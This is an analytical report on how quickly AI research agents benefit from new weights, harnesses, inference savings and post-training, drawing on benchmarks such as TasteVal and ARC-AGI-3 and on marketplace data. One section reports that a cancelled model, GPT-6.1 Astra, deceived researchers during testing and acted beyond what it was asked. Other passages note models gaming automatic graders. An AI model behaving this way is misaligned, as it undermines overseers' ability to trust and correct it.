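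Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. He found that V = W gives only exponential growth, but V = W² still gives a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), the growth of a single quantity x depends on a power of x. For any power above 1, x reaches infinity in finite time, though this takes ten times as long with a power of 1.01 as with 1.1.

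These equations don't distinguish between old and new computers. Moravec's examples of useful knowledge include faster sorting methods, which an old computer can run, and copper wiring inside chips, which it can never have. In the equations, both raise V for every computer at once. His loop is therefore faster than Solomonoff's because existing computers improve immediately, an effect separate from the researchers' productivity.

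### When the software comes last

Solomonoff, Moravec and others expected cheap hardware to lead quickly to human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines that argument. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes what he and Shulman thought would follow if the argument was wrong.

If hardware is the bottleneck, someone builds the first human-level AI as soon as a computer can run it, probably on one of the largest machines in existence. Little computing power is left for more copies, so the number of AI researchers can grow only as fast as the hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the right algorithms. When they find them, there is enough hardware to run many copies, or much faster ones, immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a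 hardware overhang as a situation in which large amounts of hardware can be diverted to powerful AI as soon as the software exists.

Chips accumulate gradually, one vintage after another (embodied improvement), but new software that suits them reaches the whole stock at once (disembodied improvement). If the stock triples every year, software that arrives three years late can run on 27 times as much computing power. Shulman and Sandberg concluded from this argument that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to take off late but sharply, and that a late, smooth takeoff is hard to defend.

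Their evidence that software was the bottleneck has held up less well. They noted that a billionfold increase in computing power since 1970 had not made AI correspondingly more intelligent. Researchers have since found, as *GATE* describes, that the computing power used to train an AI system predicts its performance well. Hardware and software have advanced together, because developers try new methods on the largest clusters they can afford.

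It is also hard to find an overhang of idle chips today. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million AI researchers for OpenAI counts the computing power that runs models, but much of that power is already used to answer customers. Moving all of the customers' share to research would roughly double OpenAI's computing power for research and cost it most of its revenue.

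The rest of the world's chips are a larger reserve. Five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly two-fifths of the world's stock. If OpenAI could take over every AI chip in the world, it would have about 17 times as much computing power for research as it had then. But the owners of those chips have other uses for them, and a developer could take them over only once.

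Some of this effect remains even when chips are heavily used. Chips that already run AI research benefit from better software as soon as it is ready, without being taken from other users. If new software doubles the work each chip can do, the half of OpenAI's chips used for research can do as much as its entire stock did before. A later breakthrough would still apply to a larger stock, but it would multiply research already under way rather than putting idle chips to work.

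## Newly trained models: how long they take to arrive and how fast they replace the old

Many of the software improvements that make old chips more productive require a training run first. Once the developer has trained and tested the new model, the improvement spreads much faster than a better machine or chip would, because the weights are easy to copy.

### From an idea to a working AI researcher

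Work on a new model begins with small experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better way to filter training data, for example, tries it on a small model because a full-size trial would cost too much. Such experiments take hours or days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight research tasks of roughly this kind and allows 40 hours of computing on a single H100 and five days in total for each attempt. Leading companies do research at a much larger scale, so their experiments can take longer.

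Ideas that work go into the next pretraining run, in which a model learns from a large collection of text and other data. Training a new model can take three months or more, and pretraining is usually the longest part. The developer settles the model's architecture and most of its data before the run begins, so a method discovered in the second week generally has to wait for the next run.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not much use as an agent. Post-training, a shorter round of further training, teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. Developers can repeat this stage, and Zhang and colleagues note that they release several versions from one pretrained base. An improvement in post-training can therefore reach AI researchers without a new pretraining run.

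Testing comes next, and it overlaps with the model's first work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three phases. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It then deploys the model internally, tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. Finally, it deploys the model externally with protections against misuse. A model can start work as an AI researcher in the second phase, so its public release date is a late estimate of when that work began.

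Developers rarely publish how long post-training and testing take, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that testing can take several rounds. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first judged that the model might reach a critical level of cybersecurity capability, then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. On September 1, 2026, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model at this level, which required stronger safeguards under the company's rules. OpenAI released the model the same month.

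### How often new models arrive

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025 and GPT-6 Astra about nine months later, with GPT-5.6 Sol among the versions in between. Releases came faster in autumn 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra in early September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and GPT-6.1 Astra as planned for October.

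Anthropic has kept up a similar pace. It released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By October 2026, when Jaffe and Sherburn published their results, it had released at least five more versions: Opus 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5, and Fable 5.0 and 5.1. That is an average of at least one every nine or ten weeks.

It is not clear from the names which of these models had a new base. Sol, Luna and the planned GPT-6.1 followed GPT-6 Astra within weeks, too soon for a three-month pretraining run begun after Astra's release. Either they shared a base with an earlier model or OpenAI had trained several bases side by side. The interval between releases is therefore a poor measure of how long a model takes to make. For example, a developer that needs four months per model can release one every two months by working on two at a time.

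Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation of why improvements arrive in steps at all. In their model, a developer's underlying capability grows steadily at a rate g, but each release has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and preparing the model for customers. A marginal improvement would win too few customers to repay that cost. The developer waits until it has accumulated an improvement of size Δ*, and the interval between releases is

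Δ*/g

A higher fixed cost makes Δ* larger and the wait longer. If capability grows twice as fast, the wait falls by less than half, because a developer that is improving quickly also has more to gain by holding out for a larger step. These calculations apply to public releases. Putting a new model to work inside the company takes less preparation, so a laboratory can presumably update its own AI researchers more often than its products.

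Competition limits how long a developer can wait to release a new model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued would lose almost 90% of its market share within a year.

### A model that failed its tests

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for instructions. Gangwar adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, among others, during internal testing.

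The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. An AI researcher needs that ability, but deception is hard to catch in a model that works for days without supervision. So testing may hold back the models that would speed up research the most.

How much this set back OpenAI's research depends on whether its staff also stopped using the model. A company can cancel a release and still run the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, which suggests that the test results also counted against internal use but does not establish that internal use ended. If it did end, OpenAI's AI researchers had to wait for another model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, so the wait would have been a month or two.

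### Replacing every copy at once

A developer that has better weights can load them onto the chips that ran the old ones without building anything, whereas a factory that buys a better machine still has its old machines. At one byte per weight, two trillion weights fill two terabytes, which a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second can copy in 40 seconds. Servers that already have the file can pass it on to others, so a developer could in principle switch all its instances within hours.

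In Solow's vintage model, the average machine lags behind the best one. After a switch to new weights, every AI researcher runs the latest version, even on a three-year-old chip, so the average one is as good as the best. But even the latest version lags behind current methods, because it embodies the ones the developer settled on before training began.

Let L be the time from settling a model's methods to putting the model to work, and T the interval between one such model and the next. On the day of the switch, the methods in use are L old. Just before the next switch they are L + T old, so the average is

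L + T/2

If a new base model takes four months, including post-training and testing, and the developer produces one every six months, the pretraining methods in use are seven months old on average. If a new post-trained version takes one month and arrives every two months, the post-training methods in use are two months old on average. These numbers are illustrative. For comparison, the average AI chip was eight to ten months behind the newest.

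If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, seven months is long enough that a base model in use would embody, on average, only about a third of the training efficiency the developer had discovered by then. By comparison, the average chip was 78% to 82% as good as a new one.

The switch slows down if the new model needs more computing power for each word it produces. If it needs twice as much, the same chips run half as many instances, so the developer has fewer but better AI researchers. The switch also slows down if the harness contains prompts and checks that suit only the old model, because someone has to revise them.

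Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly outside customers switch to new models. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies that make AI applications buy access to models from almost every major developer. Buyers there can change models by editing one line of text, but they first have to check that the new model works for their purposes and adapt their own software to it. About a third of their eventual response to a new release comes within three weeks, half within about five and a half weeks, and two-thirds within two months.

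Buyers of coding models adopt new ones faster. Half of the new frontier versions that coding applications adopt are among an application's ten most-used models in their first week on the marketplace. A new version's share of use within the application typically peaks after about three weeks. Developers' own consumer products usually switch to a new model on the day it is released.

When a laboratory uses its own model for research, a single owner decides for all the instances, as with the consumer products, but the agents do complicated work that someone has to check, as with the coding applications. Switching to a new model probably takes the laboratory between a day and a few weeks. A new chip design took six to eight months to reach half the stock of chips.

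### What new weights are worth to a researcher

*TasteVal* measures what an AI researcher gains from new weights when nearly everything else stays the same. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to separate skill at research from skill at programming, so they divided the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under test, reads the problem, describes experiments in general terms, interprets the results and decides what to try next. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the programs, runs them and reports back. Nobody tells the Coder whether its Researcher is a person or a model.

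The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts, many with recent experience at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts worked with the same Coder and the same limits on computing and time. The best human attempt at each task is used as the standard.

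The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Each run has one chip and does one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the score in half the computing time on the same hardware, not that half as many chips would be enough.

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed about 17 hours of computing to do what took the best expert 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

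From 2023 until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 5.0. If a developer brings out a new model every two months and keeps to this trend, each one makes its AI researchers almost 60% more efficient with experiments. A one-month delay leaves them with about 80% of the efficiency they would otherwise have had. This gives a rough idea of how much efficiency a laboratory could lose in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra if it also stopped using the model internally.

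The acceleration appears only in the use of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores after the full 40 hours, and on this measure models have improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months. This is possibly because scores rise steeply at first and then level off, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's best score long before the 40 hours were up.

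The division of labor does not seem to distort the results much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. But in a real laboratory, the agents that write the code also get the new model, and the benchmark leaves out this benefit of new weights because its Coder is fixed.

The benchmark probably overstates the models' ability in other ways too. Each task comes with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When four of the tasks were modified to remove that score, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more, although four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the experts with the strongest runs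 began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most combined or tuned known methods, some changed a known method substantially, and none contained a new invention. The human submissions contained none either, so this result is as much evidence about five-day tasks as about AI.

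The benchmark also starts from a fixed problem, so it does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Experts can be wrong, but the result suggests that models are further behind at judging proposals than at running experiments.

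Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the automation of AI research. The probability that better research judgment alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that judgment improves as fast in frontier research as on tasks that need one chip, and the faster trend was based on less than a year of models.

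### How quickly old versions lose their market

Zhang and colleagues used weekly sales on OpenRouter to measure the obsolescence of models. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers, from February 2024 to October 2026, and most of it was recovered from archived copies of the marketplace's web pages. They calculated each version's share of total spending on models each week.

A new version usually gains share for a few weeks while buyers adopt it, so the measurements start from its fourth week. The typical frontier version (one in the top tenth for capability at release) lost half its revenue share within the next twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. After a year it had lost 96%.

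Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of this share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely one company's models substitute for each other. These estimates come from different versions of the calculation, so they need not add up to 100%. Price cuts explain almost none of the loss, because developers rarely change a model's price after release. Occasionally the developer's own successor seems to cause most of the loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had over 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, though rivals released comparable models in the same weeks.

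A model version can lose market share without losing sales if the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and versions still on sale at the end of that year earned only about 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If it had grown only as fast as the revenue of the largest developers, the same versions would have earned 67% to 78% less.

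Developers keep serving old versions long after most buyers have left. Among 141 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, the median time from release to shutdown was 16 months. Developers gave final notice of shutdown after about 11 months, when the typical version had 2.5% of its peak share left. Some customers who have built a product around one version are slow to switch. A laboratory has less reason than these customers do to keep old weights running, since it needs the chips for new ones.

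### Programming and translation

Model versions lose share much faster in some uses than in others. In programming, which accounts for about half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks. Halving takes 15 weeks in scientific uses and about seven months in role-play. In translation, the share does not fall during the first year.

Zhang and colleagues explain the differences with a formula for how fast a version's share s declines:

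rate of decline = θ (1 − s) g

Here g is how fast the capability of competing models grows, and θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability. In programming, θ is about 3.0 and g is about 1.04 a year. With s close to zero, the share should fall by about 6% a week, and the measured rate is about 8%. For most other uses θ is around 2 or a little less, presumably because an older model is often good enough. A single mistake may make a coding agent fail a long task, so its owner has more reason to pay for the best model.

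The formula works well on average over twelve uses but fails for translation, where it predicts a decline of about 3% a week. Translation buyers keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, which may hide the decline. AI research involves a lot of programming and long chains of dependent steps, so its demand for new models is probably closer to programming's than to translation's.

### What the developer keeps

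A company that trains a model also builds up data, methods, infrastructure and base models that it can use for the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate how quickly these assets lose value by measuring how fast a developer's lead shrinks after a release puts it ahead of its leading rivals. The lead shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, while a version's share of revenue shrinks by 96%. On the logarithmic scale that economists use for such rates, versions lose value five or six times as fast as the assets used to build them.

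The second asset matters more for AI research. In the growth law, progress continues from whatever level of technology, A, the developer has reached. Replacing a model does not reduce A, because the developer carries what it learned into the successor. Even the 40% to 50% overstates the developer's loss, because its lead shrinks as rivals catch up but it keeps its knowledge.

### Why revenue share is a poor guide to research output

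The same reasoning applies to a single version. If a rival releases a better model, customers may leave, but the older model still does as much research for its developer. Only the developer's own newer models make it obsolete inside the laboratory, and they account for the smaller part of its lost share.

Revenue share also exaggerates differences in quality. On Zhang and colleagues' capability scale, the frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year, and a one-standard-deviation advantage multiplies a model's market share by about fifteen. A year-old model can therefore lose more than 90% of its share to models that are only moderately better.

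The sample is also unusual because OpenRouter's buyers are the ones most willing to switch models, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. The data also exclude everything that happens inside a laboratory before a release, when its researchers may already be using the next model.

*TasteVal* is closer to what a laboratory would want to know. The table compares how much a frontier model would retain after a year on each measure if the measured trends continue.

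| Measure | Retained after one year |
|---|---|
| Amount of research the same weights can do | 100% |
| Developer's lead over its rivals | 50–60% |
| Final score on research tasks, relative to the newest model | 57% |
| Efficiency with experimental computing, relative to the newest model | 6% |
| Share of revenue on OpenRouter | 4% |

The two research measures differ widely, and which matters more depends on what limits a laboratory's progress. If its AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, year-old weights would be nearly as obsolete in the laboratory as in the market. If they have enough time and computing to bring each project close to its best result, the old weights would still be worth more than half as much as the new ones. The 6% figure is the less certain of the two. It could be anywhere from below 1% to 19% across the confidence interval for the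 doubling time.

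## Better tools, cheaper running and learning on the job: improving models already in use

A laboratory's AI researchers can improve before its next base model is ready. A new harness changes the software around the model but not the weights. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more copies of the model. Further post-training changes the weights but takes far less time than pretraining, so it falls between embodied and disembodied improvement.

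### What a better harness adds

A model can only take account of the text in its context, which holds what it has read and written during the current task, up to some maximum length. The harness controls what goes in. If it runs the model's code and puts the error message into the context, the model can fix a mistake it would otherwise have left. The harness can also give the same problem to ten instances and keep the best answer.

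*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. The researchers reviewed five types of technique: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (code that organizes the model's work), choosing among several solutions, and generating training data. They measured the benefits as compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. In Chan and colleagues' projection, training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals about ten months of progress in training efficiency, and a gain of 20 about nineteen.

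These numbers came from existing results, not new experiments. Nor can one simply multiply them together, because different techniques help with different tasks.

Most later measurements are scores for whole systems. In December 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the startup Poetiq put its own prompts and code around the model and scored 75% on the public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This was about 15 points above the previous best, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, describes refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to revise its answer. Outside companies can add such loops to a commercial model without access to its weights.

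Putting a new model into an existing harness can take even less time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the makers of the coding agent Devin were doing this with GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched. OpenAI updated the harness of its own coding agent, Codex, at the same time. Together, the new model and the new harness finished web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, but this figure does not separate their effects. Developers can improve a harness again within days, although Ord argues that the gains from such short feedback loops run out.

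There is less evidence on how much a harness helps with research itself. In the *TasteVal* experiments, Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code as when it directed a separate coding agent. If a lab's harness is already good, dividing the work differently may not help much.

### One model with two scores

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series, show how much a harness can affect a model's score. Players must discover the rules and goals of simple two-dimensional games by trial and error, without instructions. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

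The main difference between the setups is memory. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard setup in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest part. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning. When the context fills up, it replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction.

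| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first two rows are not fully comparable, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on a semi-private set. Still, GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapted one, so new weights seem to matter at least as much as the harness here.

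Within a row the weights are the same, so the gap measures the effect of the surrounding software. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in its products, but the standard setup removes that reasoning. Some of the gap therefore comes from running the models in an unfamiliar harness. OpenAI's own AI researchers presumably use the better harness already, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI could make them 30 points better by rewriting it.

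According to The Decoder, ARC Prize's standard setup leaves out settings specific to one provider so that it can compare models fairly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% on this setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted score is a better guide to how well a model works inside the company that made it.

The comparison also changes two things at once, the retained reasoning and the compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which give a hint about which change matters more. With reasoning off, the model scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the second score is higher than the standard setup's score even at maximum effort. With reasoning off there should be little private reasoning to retain, so most of the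 gain probably came from a fuller record of the game.

A harness that the model's developer did not design would be better evidence that new software can add ability. Nvidia researchers apparently built one for Claude Opus 5, with a supervisor that manages the model's memory. The harness raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, according to SnipVote's summary of a TechCrunch story (2026). But ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with fixed rules and a definite end, which research projects lack, so better memory may help more or less in research than it does in these games.

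### Running the same weights more cheaply

A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the weights from memory. If the chips have to read 100 gigabytes of weights per token and can read 5,000 gigabytes a second, a single instance writes at most 50 tokens a second, and the parts of the chips that do arithmetic are idle most of the time.

Batching uses this idle capacity by having the chips read the weights once to produce the next token for many instances together. With 100 instances in the batch, the same chips produce up to 5,000 tokens a second. Throughput stops rising when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck or when the instances' contexts no longer fit in memory alongside the weights.

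Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data the chips must read, so each instance in the example could write up to 100 tokens a second. It also frees memory for more instances. Rounding the weights can make the model slightly worse, especially at 4 bits or fewer. A developer can convert existing weights within hours, but then has to test the result.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the small model makes four guesses and each has an 80% chance of passing, each pass yields an average of 3.4 tokens instead of one. The checking rule can guarantee that the text is statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone. Developers must train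 the small model first, but this takes much less computing than training the large one.

Batching and speculative decoding both use a chip's idle arithmetic capacity, so their gains don't multiply. A laboratory can use that capacity to run more AI researchers or to make each one faster. Faster researchers are more useful when a project has many steps that must happen in order.

All three techniques are already common, and a laboratory that uses them cannot gain from adopting them again. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers starts from the tokens OpenAI can generate per day, so it already includes any savings the company had made, and only further savings would raise it.

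Developers seldom publish how much each technique saves them, and the best recent measurements are of the tokens a task takes. In July, OpenAI found that the adapted setup let GPT-5.6 Sol get its higher score with a sixth of the output tokens. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both setups, ARC Prize found that the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens in total, so the same number of tokens would cover almost twice as many games. Across all the runs, it was also about 3.7 times as fast. A harness can therefore make a laboratory's AI researchers better and also let it run more of them at the same time.

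New weights can also save tokens. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the models match Anthropic's best scores at a much lower price in most of OpenAI's charts, though OpenAI chose which charts to show. This saving is embodied because it came with a new model, whereas a better way of batching would also make last year's model cheaper to run.

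### Further training of the same base

Post-training is strictly an embodied improvement, but the wait is much shorter than for a new base model.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If pretraining occupies a cluster for three months, fine-tuning at that rate would take less than a day on the same cluster. The figure is probably too low for current models, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and an automatic check scores its attempts.

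Preparing those tasks also takes time. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers. One of its engineers typically spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failure observed in a leading model. A hundred engineers can correct a hundred failures in the same week, and AI researchers might eventually do this work. Training and testing would still come afterward, so a wait of several weeks seems more realistic than a day.

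Improving models already in use can produce a lot of progress. Forethought argues that the limited supply of good text on the internet held AI back in 2025, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a more recent example. It came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra and scored 7.6 points higher on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, though OpenAI may have given it a new base model.

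Post-training usually cannot make use of a discovery about architecture, which has to wait for the next base model. But it can determine how useful a new harness is. OpenAI's models benefit from retained reasoning partly because they were trained with it. A laboratory that invents a new kind of memory might get some of the benefit the same day and the rest only after another round of post-training.

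### What one instance can teach the others

Like people, a running model can also improve at a job to some extent by doing it. It does this by using what is in its context, without any change to its weights. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in a shorthand it had made up. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists in order three changes it planned to make to two colored mechanisms. On the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

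ARC Prize also tried the model in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth program checked the model's predictions against what happened.

When an instance finishes its task, the next one starts with the same weights and none of this experience. But notes and programs are ordinary files. If the harness saves them, a developer can give them to every other instance within minutes, so this disembodied improvement spreads almost immediately. A file only helps an instance with a similar problem, though, and a million instances would produce more notes than any of them could read. One possible solution is a harness by Alexis Fox and co-authors, which Faisal describes. It keeps a full record of what the model saw and did, which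 the model can search with code. It serves one agent at a time, but many agents could in principle share such a record.

Files are also a limited way to share new research. As Forethought points out, models learned about the Transformer, the architecture behind most of them, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that used it, rather than from the paper that introduced it. When an AI researcher discovers a new technique, no such material exists. Its report can reach all the other instances at once, but they will understand the new technique less well than older techniques covered in their training data.

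A developer can get experience into the weights by using records of its agents' work in the next round of post-training. This takes weeks, and all instances receive the result together. Continual learning would remove most of the wait by updating the weights as the model works. Reed, writing in May 2026, treats a good method for this as not yet invented. Forethought is more hopeful about learning in context, which already needs far fewer examples than training does but is less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods. Forethought expects that fixing these limits would require models to store thoughts in a form other than words.

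Continual learning would also cause practical problems. Batching is efficient because the chips can read one set of weights for all the instances in a batch. If each instance learned its own weights, the chips would have to read a different set for each one, and much of that efficiency would be lost. Storing what each instance learns as a small addition to shared weights would reduce this problem. Safety tests would also be harder to interpret, because the model would keep changing after it passed them.

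### Learning from wide deployment

If developers solve these problems, progress might come from using AI rather than from inventing better training methods. A million instances working for one day accumulate about 2,700 years of experience. A developer could merge what they had learned and send the result back to all of them, whereas a person can't pass on a career's worth of skill to a million colleagues. Reed quotes with approval the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

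The calculation overstates how much the instances would learn, because many of them would learn the same things. A million agents that do similar bookkeeping for a day do not gain a million different days of experience. Some things also take a long time to learn, however many agents there are. For instance, it may take a year to find out whether a business strategy worked.

Reed agrees that AI has to learn through deployment, and concludes that a data center cannot produce general superintelligence on its own, because models get good at what they practice and the practice data for most jobs do not exist. There is plenty of writing about how to run a company, but hardly any record of the individual steps. Training on such writing is like learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. Being able to learn from fewer examples does not help if there are none. Reed thinks simulations do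 not help much either, because a laboratory can't tell whether a simulated customer or voter behaves like a real one. A model that practices against a flawed test learns to pass the test. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

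Reed extends the argument to continual learning. Evolution tested human learning on a whole world of problems, but AI researchers in a data center would not have enough real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

Forethought answers this kind of objection by separating a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, can train a network to master either game. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. AI researchers could therefore develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and expect it to work in ordinary jobs too. The data for those jobs could then be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies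 may refuse to share the recordings, but Forethought expects competition and high prices to persuade many of them.

The objection is weaker for AI research. Reed accepts that programming is an exception, because the code is a record of the work. An AI company also does AI research every day, so it can see where its agents fail and make practice tasks from those failures. Forethought concedes that there is much less data on how to choose good research directions, and that this could delay the full automation of AI research.

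Forethought also concedes that AI researchers will at first be worse at using their own inventions than at using techniques that people have written about at length. It calls this the paradigm tax, and expects that it will slow an intelligence explosion but that progress will still accelerate. In its example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second is still much shorter than the first.

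This assumes that the tax shrinks along with the steps. Part of it might not shrink, because the surest way to teach a model a new technique is to train it on many examples, and a training run takes time however good the researchers are. If the tax were a fixed two months per step, the steps would take six months and then three months. Progress would still speed up at first, but no later step could take less than two months.

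## The record of algorithmic progress: how much of it needed a new training run

Past progress gives some idea of how often AI researchers would have to wait for a new training run. Several groups have estimated how fast AI software became more efficient, and the main inventions behind the gains are well known. Nobody has measured how much of the gain developers could have applied to existing models.

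### Measuring efficiency

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by picking a level of performance and tracking the training compute needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years.

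Language models are harder to compare because few people retrain old ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked mostly from published results instead, for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. It falls as the model gets more weights (N) and more training text (D):

loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

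The researchers assumed that each weight and each token became more effective at a constant yearly rate, and they fitted the two rates to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the two rates together give the fall in the compute needed. The compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 6.3 to 1.8 times. The 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' projection is at the fast end of that confidence interval.

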